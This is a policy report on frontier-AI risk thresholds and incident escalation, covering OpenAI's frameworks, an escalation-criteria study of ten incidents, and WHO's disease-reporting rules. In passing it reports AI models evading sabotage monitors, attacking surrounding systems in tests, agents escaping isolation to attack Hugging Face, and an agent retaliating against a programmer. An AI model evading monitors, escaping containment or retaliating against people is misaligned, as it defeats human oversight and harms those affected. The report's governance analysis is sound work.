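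OpenAI approved its own safeguards without a published standard for the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework as of 18 August, but searches found no new version, and OpenAI's September announcement still quoted the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI had expected to make the update before any model became Critical, but apparently had not done so when one did.

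The evidence for the safeguards was also less certain than the evidence for the capability. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after the release, warned that observing no failures did not establish reliability, and that Astra's awareness of being tested limited what the results could show. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this weakness on the day of the release.

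### Five tests for tracking a risk

OpenAI tracks a capability in its framework only if the risk passes all five of these tests:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify how the capability would cause severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severity.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
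5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

These tests keep the list short, but the second and fifth exclude some risks for reasons unrelated to how bad they are. A new kind of harm is often hard to measure because nobody has studied it. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections, may never pass the fifth test even if the total damage is enormous.

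Nuclear and radiological risk shows how measurement can matter more than severity. OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. The framework moved it to a second list of "research categories", risks that the company wants to understand better before setting thresholds. That list also includes long-range autonomy and a model's ability to undermine safeguards, both of which mattered in the Hugging Face attack. Research categories don't trigger a halt, but they are useful for risks that might otherwise be overlooked.

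The first version of the framework included persuasion, but neither list in the second version does. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole, and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm.

The old Critical level for persuasion described content that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced that needing help from society excused OpenAI from tracking such an ability. He also mentioned that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended making persuasion at least a research category. That suggestion was reasonable, because OpenAI's objection applies to today's political spam but not to a model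 that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a model could presumably persuade people to cause the other harms on the list.

### The return of manipulation

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complied with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion about 13 months earlier. It returned as "harmful manipulation", most likely because an outside body had written that part of the list.

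The return of manipulation changed little in practice. The new document divides cyber capability into three tiers, the upper two of which closely follow High and Critical, but it sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That could be true of influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but under this approach no level of manipulative ability triggers anything before release. A regulator can more easily require a company to list a risk than to find a threshold for it.

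Loss of control does have three tiers, although OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory too. A model reaches the second tier if, for example, it can "reliably evade detection" across many kinds of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Astra could "sometimes" evade such monitors when told to. Whether a future model moves up a tier may depend on the difference between "sometimes" and "reliably."

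Other companies have classified the same risks differently. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that year listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed more investigation but set no formal threshold for them, while OpenAI had two. The companies were looking at similar models and research, so the differences probably came from their judgments about what a list is for.

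### When the author applies the list

In Georgia, the legislature wrote the aggravating factors, a prosecutor chose which to allege, a jury decided whether the evidence proved them, and a court reviewed the result. OpenAI does the equivalent of all four jobs when it rates a model, though this comparison is the report's own. The company also designs the tests and can amend its list of thresholds afterwards.

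One benefit of letting OpenAI make these decisions itself is speed. It restricted work on Astra within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical, whereas the EU needed about eleven months to ban nudification apps. OpenAI also knows its models better than any outsider does. It did not always decide in its own favour in 2026, since it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on uncertain evidence and accepted costly delays to Astra.

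OpenAI has fairly good reasons for flexibility. It describes the framework as a living document because models, tests and methods of drawing out abilities keep changing. The ExploitBench result also supports flexibility. A fixed rule that classified any model as Critical at a score of 90% could have included a harmless model that had merely seen the answers, and it would have missed a dangerous one whenever the benchmark didn't test the relevant skill.

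More troubling, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's. The framework's reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less once a similar model is available. But OpenAI itself would judge whether most of these conditions were met, at a time when it had a commercial reason to find that they were.

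The February dispute illustrates the main danger better than Astra does. OpenAI explained what its own rule meant in the same report that announced the release, so no one could challenge the explanation beforehand. A company could remain free to revise its thresholds but publish any new interpretation before a release depends on it. An outside evaluator could then check the model against wording the company had already committed to.

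California's SB 53 provides some outside control, but perhaps over the wrong document. OpenAI says the *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document the law requires it to publish, and that the Preparedness Framework can go further than the law demands. The governance framework repeats the Critical cyber threshold almost word for word as its third tier. It says OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but it does not explicitly promise to halt development when a model reaches that tier.

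## A test of escalation criteria on ten AI incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a list of triggers on ten past incidents. Gomez, Ball and colleagues wanted to know when an AI incident should lead governments and companies in several countries to coordinate their response, which they call escalation. They started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and kept eight.

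### Eight questions in order

An assessor asks the following questions about an incident:

1. Was an AI system a cause of it?
2. Is the system in scope, or does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Has one of three urgent dangers arisen: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a developer with no confirmed ability to stop its system?
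4. Does the incident belong to a pattern of related ones?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does that harm reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that calls for international coordination?
7. Has it done irreversible harm in one country that has consequences for others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

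The assessor discards the incident if the answer to question 1 or 2 is no, and escalates it if the answer to question 3, 5, 6 or 7 is yes. A yes to question 8 and some answers to question 6 lead only to an alert, which shares information. Question 4 does not determine the outcome by itself, but if the incident belongs to a pattern, the assessor adds up the harm from all the related incidents before continuing.

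As with Georgia's aggravating factors, meeting one criterion is enough. But the flowchart has no selection stage for deciding whether an incident that meets a criterion needs an international response. The comparison with Georgia is this reference's own. Gomez and colleagues describe their framework as an input to decision-makers' deliberation, not a substitute for it, so officials would presumably make that choice afterwards.

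### Five escalations, two alerts and three discards

| Incident | Result | Deciding question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | 5 |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | 6 |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | 6 |
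| AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | 8 |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | 1 |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI's decision not to alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence's influence campaign | Escalate | 5 |
| Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | 5 |

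Two of the three discards do not follow from the criteria as written. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the accused doctor had used AI. Under question 1, an assessor who is that unsure should keep the case open and look for more evidence. Gomez and colleagues discarded the Israeli case because it was military, but their criteria exclude no domains, and they estimated its harm at level 5. If they had followed their own criteria, they would have escalated six incidents, kept one open and discarded only the school shooting. They do suggest adding a "hold for investigation" status and a way to refer military cases elsewhere.

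Moltbook is the clearer of the two near misses. In January 2026 security researchers got into its database in under three minutes. They found about 1.5 million access tokens, which an attacker could have used to impersonate AI agents, some with financial permissions. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 but thought an attacker could have caused harm at level 4 or 5.

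Aviation authorities require reports of near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, and it lists the boundary between a near miss and an incident as an open problem. Question 8 is also difficult because assessors must judge how bad things might have been. An assessor who imagines severe outcomes could put almost any security flaw at level 4. That over-inclusion is tolerable while the only result is an alert.

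### The Grok images, step by step

The Grok images are a cumulative harm. Thousands of people acted separately, and no single image would have called for an international response.

Gomez and colleagues were confident that AI was a cause, and they found that no exclusion applied and none of the three urgent dangers was present. At question 4 they assessed the images together, because people were using the same tool in the same way. Grok was producing about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but the combined harm to privacy and rights still reached only level 3. They escalated the incident at question 6, because investigations in twelve jurisdictions confirmed that the harm had crossed borders. Question 7 also supported escalation, because nobody can take the images back.

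The level 3 rating looks too low. The scale's upper levels depend mainly on tangible damage, and an assessor rates each kind of harm separately, so several level 3 harms never add up to a level 4. Who the victims are also has no effect on the rating. AI Forensics, whose findings the paper cites, reported that nearly 10% of the images it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the severity when an incident affects vulnerable people.

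Escalation also works only if someone acts on it. A commentary in Just Security calls the Grok images "an easy case" because no country protects sexual images of children as free speech, but argues that the global response still failed.

### Psychological harm among chatbot users

The chatbot case has no obvious beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have shown those signs without a chatbot, but nobody can say which, so Gomez and colleagues had only medium confidence on question 1.

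The case easily passed questions 2 and 3. At question 4, Gomez and colleagues found a pattern across companies, because different models flatter users and reinforce their emotions in similar ways. Question 6 was harder to answer than it had been for Grok, because OpenAI did not break its figure down by country and most of the confirmed deaths and hospital admissions came from American reports. They inferred from the chatbots' worldwide use that the harm crossed borders. They escalated the case because the harm was continuing and the deaths were irreversible.

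The paper's account of question 5 is inconsistent. An appendix puts the combined harm from chatbots at level 4, which should have ended the assessment there. The main text says that neither this case nor the Grok images reached level 4 in any category. Elsewhere it says that the severity question did catch the Grok images and that their combined harm was level 4 or 5.

The result was the same each time because question 6 led to escalation whenever question 5 did not. Several routes to escalation make the framework less sensitive to one bad rating. But for a harm confined to one country, the difference between level 3 and level 4 could determine whether the incident is escalated.

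### Four faults in existing rules

Gomez and colleagues also used the exercise to look for faults in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. One is that the laws' triggers mostly require confirmed harm. SB 53's item on stolen model weights, for instance, requires a death or injury. A developer may notice that someone has copied its weights but is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Question 3 is their attempt to list such cases.

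One of the paper's examples does not support its argument well. OpenAI closed the account of a person who later carried out a school shooting but did not tell the police, because the case fell short of the company's internal threshold. Not telling them may have been a serious mistake, but the paper's own criteria exclude the incident at question 1 because AI did not cause the shooting.

The attack on Hugging Face, three months after the paper, is a better test because the designers could not have had it in mind. This reference, not the paper, applies the criteria to it. The agents had escaped their isolation, but OpenAI could apparently have shut them down once it noticed, so question 3 as worded may not cover them. The paper's summary describes the same trigger as a system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer", and the agents fit that description. Under question 3's narrower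 wording, the attack might produce only an alert.

The second fault is that the laws apply their thresholds to one incident at a time. SB 53 counts deaths and damage from "a single incident", so a thousand small harms with one cause may never qualify. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) handles this better. It requires banks to group computer failures that share a root cause and occur within a rolling six-month window, then compare the total with the thresholds for a major incident. One of those thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. If the same faulty software caused three outages in a month, each affecting 40,000 different clients, the bank would count 120,000 affected clients, which is above the threshold.

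Gomez and colleagues adapt this idea with shorter windows:

| Shared cause | Example | Window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | The same model or training data | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Similar companion chatbots | About 60 days |
| Capability | Flattery or invented facts in different models | About 90 days |

The windows may be too short for deliberate campaigns. Investigators connected the Russian incidents months or years after some of them happened, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired window. It also has no category for incidents by the same attacker.

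The capability category has the opposite problem. Chatbots from every company invent facts, so an assessor could group thousands of unrelated mistakes and push the total to level 4. Each grouping rule may be reasonable, as each of Arizona's aggravating factors was, but together the rules exclude little. Assessors need a limit on what counts as the same cause, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed limit.

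The third fault is that some thresholds, such as the AI Act's item on fundamental rights, are hard to test. Before using that item, a developer would have to work out which EU obligations apply, what breaches them and what evidence of a breach would look like in its own data. Gomez and colleagues want officials to agree on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs. Stewart's test of physical abuse was a similar substitute for Georgia's catch-all factor. The conflicting ratings of the Grok images suggest that the framework's own severity scale also needs measurable substitutes.

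Finally, the laws wrongly treat a continuing harm as a single event. The chatbot case will meet question 6 for as long as people around the world use the same chatbots. If officials escalate it permanently, they stop learning anything from the escalation, but if they escalate it only once, they may not notice when the harm gets worse.

### Watching for an abnormal change

As a remedy, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which they take from finance. Banks lose money to fraud all the time, so their supervisors compare losses with a normal level and step in only when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

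AI companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI counted users with signs of illness, while Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000. Neither figure can be used to check the other. Companies would then have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, and finally someone would have to set the tolerances. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) also calls for agreed baselines for this kind of harm.

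A calculation that is not in the paper shows how a tolerance might work. Suppose 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, and a company checks a random million users each week. It should find about 700, with a typical chance variation of about 26, the square root of 700. A count above 780 would exceed the expected number by about three times that variation, and so would be worth reporting. If the company checked only 10,000 users, it would expect seven and the count would have to reach about 15 to be worth reporting, so the company could miss a doubling of the rate.

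Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Under this approach, a company would have to report that increase if it exceeded the tolerance.

The method accepts whatever level of harm exists when monitoring starts, so a company with a dangerous chatbot would begin with a high baseline. If the baseline moved with recent data, a slow increase might never look abnormal. Because the method tracks a rate, the number of people harmed could also double along with the number of users without triggering escalation. Fixed ceilings on both the rate and the total would help, though someone would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

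Changes in the rate are also hard to detect without good data, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They used statistical methods to identify periods of higher and lower risk in 75 self-driving car incidents from a public database that relies on media reports. When they compared the results with the collision reports that companies must file in California, agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts who read the same data found changes that the statistical methods had missed. Compulsory reports and usage figures may therefore matter more than a sophisticated formula.

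The deepfake study shows the danger of a moving baseline. The estimated risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months of data. A trigger based only on sudden changes would have gone off once, and anyone who then reset the baseline would have recorded more than three years of increased risk as normal.

### Why the designers left out novelty

Gomez and colleagues considered asking whether an incident was unprecedented, as the international health regulations do, but decided against it. They argued that novelty alone is not enough, since a new kind of incident that harms nobody and cannot spread needs no international response. They also thought that assessors would find novelty hard to judge, and that questions 4 and 8 already covered the part of it that matters.

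The first argument would exclude criteria they kept. Irreversible harm is not enough for escalation either, but it is still useful as part of a test, so question 7 requires both irreversible harm and consequences in other countries.

The other questions don't really cover novelty either. If an incident matches no earlier one at question 4, the assessor evaluates it on its own. The paper describes such an incident as "unmatched", but no later question uses that fact. Question 8 applies only when someone has narrowly averted harm that would have reached level 4 or 5.

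In February 2026, an AI agent researched a programmer who had rejected its work, then published a blog post alleging bias. The harm was level 2 or 3, and nobody had averted anything, because the post was public. Gomez and colleagues still issued an alert under question 8, reasoning that such retaliation could become severe if many agents did it. An alert seems right, but they had to stretch the question to justify it. The case was worth sharing largely because an AI agent had retaliated against someone for rejecting its work, and the criteria did not cover that.

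Their concern about feasibility is more convincing. Every new model does something for the first time, and incident databases are too patchy to show reliably what has happened before. But assessors already have to estimate for question 8 how severe a harm would have been if it had happened, which is no easier than judging novelty. Novelty could reasonably lead to an alert, even if it never led to escalation on its own.

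### How much ten incidents can show

Gomez and colleagues chose their ten incidents to cover different risks and difficult cases. That is a good way to find faults in a framework, but the five escalations out of ten can't show how often the criteria would escalate incidents in general. The ten are also less than 1% of the 1,200 incidents that the public AI Incident Database held in October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues, and two of them overlap, because planting propaganda in training data was part of the larger Russian campaign.

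The test also does not measure false alarms, since it did not set out to include trivial incidents. If the criteria wrongly escalated 5% of trivial incidents, even a test on ten of them would have about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of finding no false alarms.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements. They also designed the criteria themselves, and they kept the near-miss question partly because it did well on these incidents. A fairer test would use new incidents, with outside experts deciding beforehand which ones deserved escalation.

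Searches up to early December 2026 found no test of such criteria on a larger set of incidents and no measurement of whether different assessors reach the same result. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July that incidents had no standard classification method as they come in, and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The open problems they list include validating definitions and deciding how to count a harm spread across many people.

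Two other studies have measured agreement on labels for describing AI incidents, but not on criteria for escalating them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had two people label 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. Their agreement on the published categories ranged from a kappa of 0.91, for action by courts and police, to 0.17, for protections against conflicts of interest. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covered 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them.

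The conflict-of-interest category shows why percentage agreement can mislead. The two people agreed on 97% of the records, but mostly because they both left the label off. Of the ten records that at least one of them had labelled, they agreed on one. Kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>), where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, here 96.4%. Escalation should also be rare, so two assessors could agree almost all the time and still disagree about most of the incidents that might need escalation.

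*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language-model software with a large collection of recorded incidents. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may have been no better than chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data. The experts may still have been right, because a list of risks should include dangers that have not yet caused many recorded incidents.

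Gomez and colleagues suggest exercises in which policymakers, developers and members of the public work through incidents together. These exercises would reveal more if participants first rated each incident separately, and if most incidents were ordinary ones that nobody would want to escalate.

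## Disease reporting: from a fixed list to a list with a decision test

Governments once had to report an outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) only if the disease was on a short list. Since 2007 they have also had to report unlisted events that meet a test, even if nobody yet knows the cause. Gomez and colleagues borrowed from these rules for their AI criteria. Researchers have tried the disease-reporting test on far more cases than the ten AI incidents.

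### Four diseases, then three

WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1969) named four diseases: cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. A government had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning about a first case. Member states dropped smallpox in 1981, after its eradication.

The list left out serious threats, so governments had no duty to report HIV, Ebola or a new type of influenza. It also covered too much, because one case of a listed disease may threaten nobody abroad. WHO's *Global Crises* (2002) explained that the danger also depends on the size of an outbreak, how fast it spreads and how close it is to a border or an airport. It warned that "any disease list could become obsolete the day after it was printed".

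Governments also feared losing trade and tourism if they reported outbreaks promptly, and a better list would not have solved that problem. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) called this fear one of the major obstacles to making the rules work. The fear was reasonable, since India lost an estimated $1.7 billion when other countries overreacted to its 1994 plague outbreak.

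In 1995, WHO's member states asked for a thorough revision of the rules. The first idea was to replace the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, or sets of symptoms, which doctors could report before they knew the cause. After trials in 22 countries, WHO concluded that reporting syndromes was useful within a country but unsuitable for international rules. Its 2003 report does not explain why, but the failure is a caution against trying to cover unforeseen AI incidents by listing kinds of harm instead of causes. By May 2002, WHO's staff had drafted four questions to ask about any event.

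In early 2003, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new disease, spread between countries, and nothing in the Regulations required governments to report it. In May, WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, cited "the inadequacy of the current Regulations" in their resolution *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). They asked WHO to start using reports from unofficial sources and to alert other countries when necessary, without waiting for the new rules.

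SARS made the reform more urgent, but it did not produce the four questions or bring forward the planned completion date. WHO had already told its board in January 2003 that it expected to finish in 2005. Member states adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005 (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*), and the rules took effect in June 2007.

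### Annex 2, step by step

The test is in Annex 2 of the Regulations. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current version. Officials first sort an event into one of three groups.

| Event | What officials must do |
| --- | --- |
| Smallpox, wild polio, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS | Notify WHO of even one case |
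| Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and similar fevers, West Nile fever, or a disease of special local concern | Apply the four questions |
| Any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause | Apply the four questions |

Cholera and yellow fever, which governments once had to report automatically, now go through the questions. The last row is a catch-all, but Georgia's jurors had only adjectives to apply to a murder, whereas health officials have to answer these questions:

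1. Is the public health impact serious? Illness among health staff is one sign that it is.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? An unknown cause counts.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Before that, it has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. The government should therefore notify WHO within three days of national officials receiving the report. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents.

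Suppose doctors in a port city are treating 15 people for severe pneumonia. Tests for known infections are negative, two nurses have fallen ill, and the first patient came home from abroad a week earlier. Under the old list, officials would not have had to report this. Under Annex 2, the event belongs in the third group because its cause is unknown. The nurses' illness suggests a serious impact, and the unknown cause makes the event unusual. Those two yes answers mean officials must notify WHO, even though nobody has died and no virus has been identified. The first patient's trip would probably give a third yes.

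In 2024, member states added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause". The earlier wording already covered events of unknown cause, so the addition resembles the aggravating factors that legislators added for murders their lists already covered. It may still help an official who is hesitating to report such a cluster.

Requiring two yeses makes the test narrower than a list where one is enough. Suppose each of the four questions gets a yes for 30% of events, independently of the others. The chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. The chance of at least two is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> − (4 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>3</sup>), or about 35%.

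However, WHO's guidance makes a yes easy to reach. It divides the four questions into eleven smaller ones, and a yes to any of these counts as a yes to the main question it belongs to. For example, enquiries from the international media are enough for a yes to question 4, so an unusual event that foreign reporters ask about could qualify even if it harmed hardly anyone.

### How well the test works on paper

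Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented scenarios to the 193 national offices responsible for notifying WHO, and 142 replied (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). Seven experts assessed the same scenarios, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of them gave it.

The experts considered five of the events notifiable, and between 76% and 91% of offices agreed about each one. They considered four others not notifiable, and only 42% to 60% of offices agreed about each of those. The experts could not agree about an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. A typical office correctly classified four of the five notifiable events but only two of the four non-notifiable ones.

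One scenario described a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers. Fewer than 60% of offices gave the same answer about its risk of international spread, yet at least 76% decided it was notifiable. An advantage of asking for any two yeses is that officials can disagree about one question and still reach the same decision.

The offices did not always follow the rule, and 64% of them made at least one decision that contradicted their own answers to the four questions. They answered yes to two or more questions in 71% of assessments but considered only 66% notifiable. Their judgement seems to have helped. Had it followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have correctly left out one of the four unimportant events instead of two, and would have been no significantly better at finding important ones. But these officials had nothing to lose by reporting an imaginary outbreak,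 and in a real one a government could use the same freedom to avoid an embarrassing report.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested the four questions on 175 real events, including new pathogens and drug-resistant infections, in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*. One investigator answered the questions using only what was known at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

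| Experts' judgement | Events | Test required a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of international concern | 46 | 44 (96%) |
| Not of international concern | 129 | 80 (62%) |

The test missed very few important events, but it also selected most of the unimportant ones. The investigator's answers matched the experts' 50% of the time on seriousness and 58% on unusualness, compared with 81% on spread and 96% on restrictions.

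This is better evidence than the invented scenarios provide, but it is limited because the experts judged the events by past-tense versions of the same four questions. The study therefore shows how well early answers predict later ones, but not whether these are the right questions. A harmful event that none of the four questions covers would count as correctly left out.

The number of false alarms also depends on which events officials assess. About a quarter of the events in this study were of real concern. If the share were 5%, a thousand events would include 50 real ones, and the test would catch about 48 of them. It would also flag about 589 of the other 950, so fewer than 8% of reports would concern a real international threat. Edelstein and colleagues think that over-reporting is acceptable while governments send few notifications, because a missed epidemic is much worse than a needless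 report.

### Late and missing reports

In practice, WHO received too few reports. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit from the period which found that national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". Since the offices did well at recognising notifiable events on paper, the researchers suspected obstacles inside countries, such as weak disease surveillance, slow communication and political or economic worries.

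A survey of 133 national offices supports that explanation. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports that 89% considered the 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. When asked about contacting WHO early, 28% worried about unnecessary media attention and 18% about unnecessary restrictions on trade or travel.

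Many offices also lacked the information they needed. Almost all received data about new types of influenza, but only 29% received data about radioactive spills. Although the test covers both, health officials cannot apply it to a spill that another ministry has not told them about.

*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* later found that 13% of respondents had never notified WHO of a potential emergency, though some countries may have had nothing to report. Another 5% said they had once decided against notifying. One explained that officials had applied the test late, and another wrote "maybe fear of its impact". The 5% figure is probably too low, because few officials would admit to this.

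The open test can cover events that no list of diseases would include. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts 24 American reports posted on WHO's secure website by December 2011. Half concerned influenza, but the others included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill.

When a government doesn't report an outbreak, WHO can act on reports from other sources. It must ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever information is available. This partly makes up for missing notifications, but WHO still depends on someone noticing the outbreak.

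### The pandemic emergency level

WHO's Director-General decides separately whether a notified event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after considering the government's information, the Annex 2 test, a committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the risks.

Annex 2 resembles an eligibility stage, and the Director-General's decision resembles a selection stage. Unlike a capital jury, the Director-General can consider a case that never passed the first stage, because WHO may have learned of it from a doctor or a newspaper. The second stage can therefore catch some cases that the first wrongly leaves out.

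The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General must first find an emergency of international concern, then decide whether a communicable disease is causing it and whether it meets all four of these conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding those countries' health systems' capacity to respond, or is at high risk of doing so;
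- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving whole governments and societies.

The notification test requires a yes to any two of its questions, while this one requires every condition to be met. The stricter requirement makes sense because a needless report does little harm, but a needless pandemic declaration could do a great deal. The Director-General can still act before hospitals are full, because the test accepts a "high risk".

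The weakness is that the articles on WHO's response give it no extra powers at the higher level. These articles, including WHO's duty to help countries get medicines and vaccines, apply to any emergency of international concern, "including a pandemic emergency", so for now the higher level serves mainly as a stronger warning. A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, may add more. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the treaty's annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines was still unfinished in November 2026, and governments now aim to finish it by May 2027.

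The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, but the date was a year later for four that had rejected an earlier set of amendments. Any country could opt out by rejecting the new text in time. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft that governments prepared for a meeting in September 2026, welcomed the amendments but described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

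### Companies reporting on their own products

An AI rule could copy the way Annex 2 deals with unknown causes. A developer whose agents did something nobody could explain would have to answer a few questions about the event, without first deciding which listed kind of incident it was. It also would not have to wait for an injury, as it does under most of SB 53's items. (This comparison and those below are this reference's own.)

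The four questions would need changes for AI, however. Nearly every new model does something unusual, and people in many countries use the leading chatbots, so the answers to questions 2 and 3 would often be yes whatever the incident. A chatbot's odd but harmless new mistake could then be reportable. Asking whether an event is unusual is useful for disease because health officials know roughly how many cases to expect in a given place and season, but AI developers rarely have such a baseline.

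The biggest difference is that a government usually did not cause the outbreak it reports, and it may get help in return. During what was then the largest recorded Ebola outbreak, the affected country notified WHO as soon as it suspected the first cases, and WHO credits the prompt response with helping to keep the country's borders open. An AI company, by contrast, would be reporting a possible fault in its own product, perhaps to a government that could sue it. If governments hesitate to report outbreaks they did not cause, companies will probably hesitate more.

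Companies also control more of the evidence. Doctors, laboratories and neighbouring countries may notice patients in an outbreak, but an incident on a developer's own computers may leave traces only in the developer's logs. Outsiders can sometimes report an incident, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the break-in, but the agents' earlier use of message boards inside OpenAI had no outside victim to report it.

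Governments have one advantage over WHO. They can penalise a company, demand its records and send inspectors, while WHO cannot search a country's ministries or fine it for failing to report. A government could also give employees a protected way to report incidents and require the company to respond to each report within 24 hours, the same deadline countries have for responding to WHO.

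## A two-stage trigger scheme for frontier AI, worked through

The scheme below is original to this report. No legislature or company has adopted it, and a drafter would have to replace its illustrative numbers. It borrows Georgia's separation of eligibility from selection and WHO's method of counting yes answers.

The scheme's three tiers are notification, escalated review, and restriction or halt. At each tier, someone must first find that a listed fact is present. Officials then consider anything the developer offers in its defence and decide what to do.

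### What each mistake costs

Nobody can reverse a wrongful execution. Suppose that executing someone wrongly is ten times as bad as sparing a murderer who deserved death. Jurors who wanted to do the least harm on average would then choose death only if they were more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that the defendant deserved it. An unneeded review of an AI system takes only time and money, while missing a dangerous system could do far more harm, so reviewers should act on much weaker evidence than those jurors would need.

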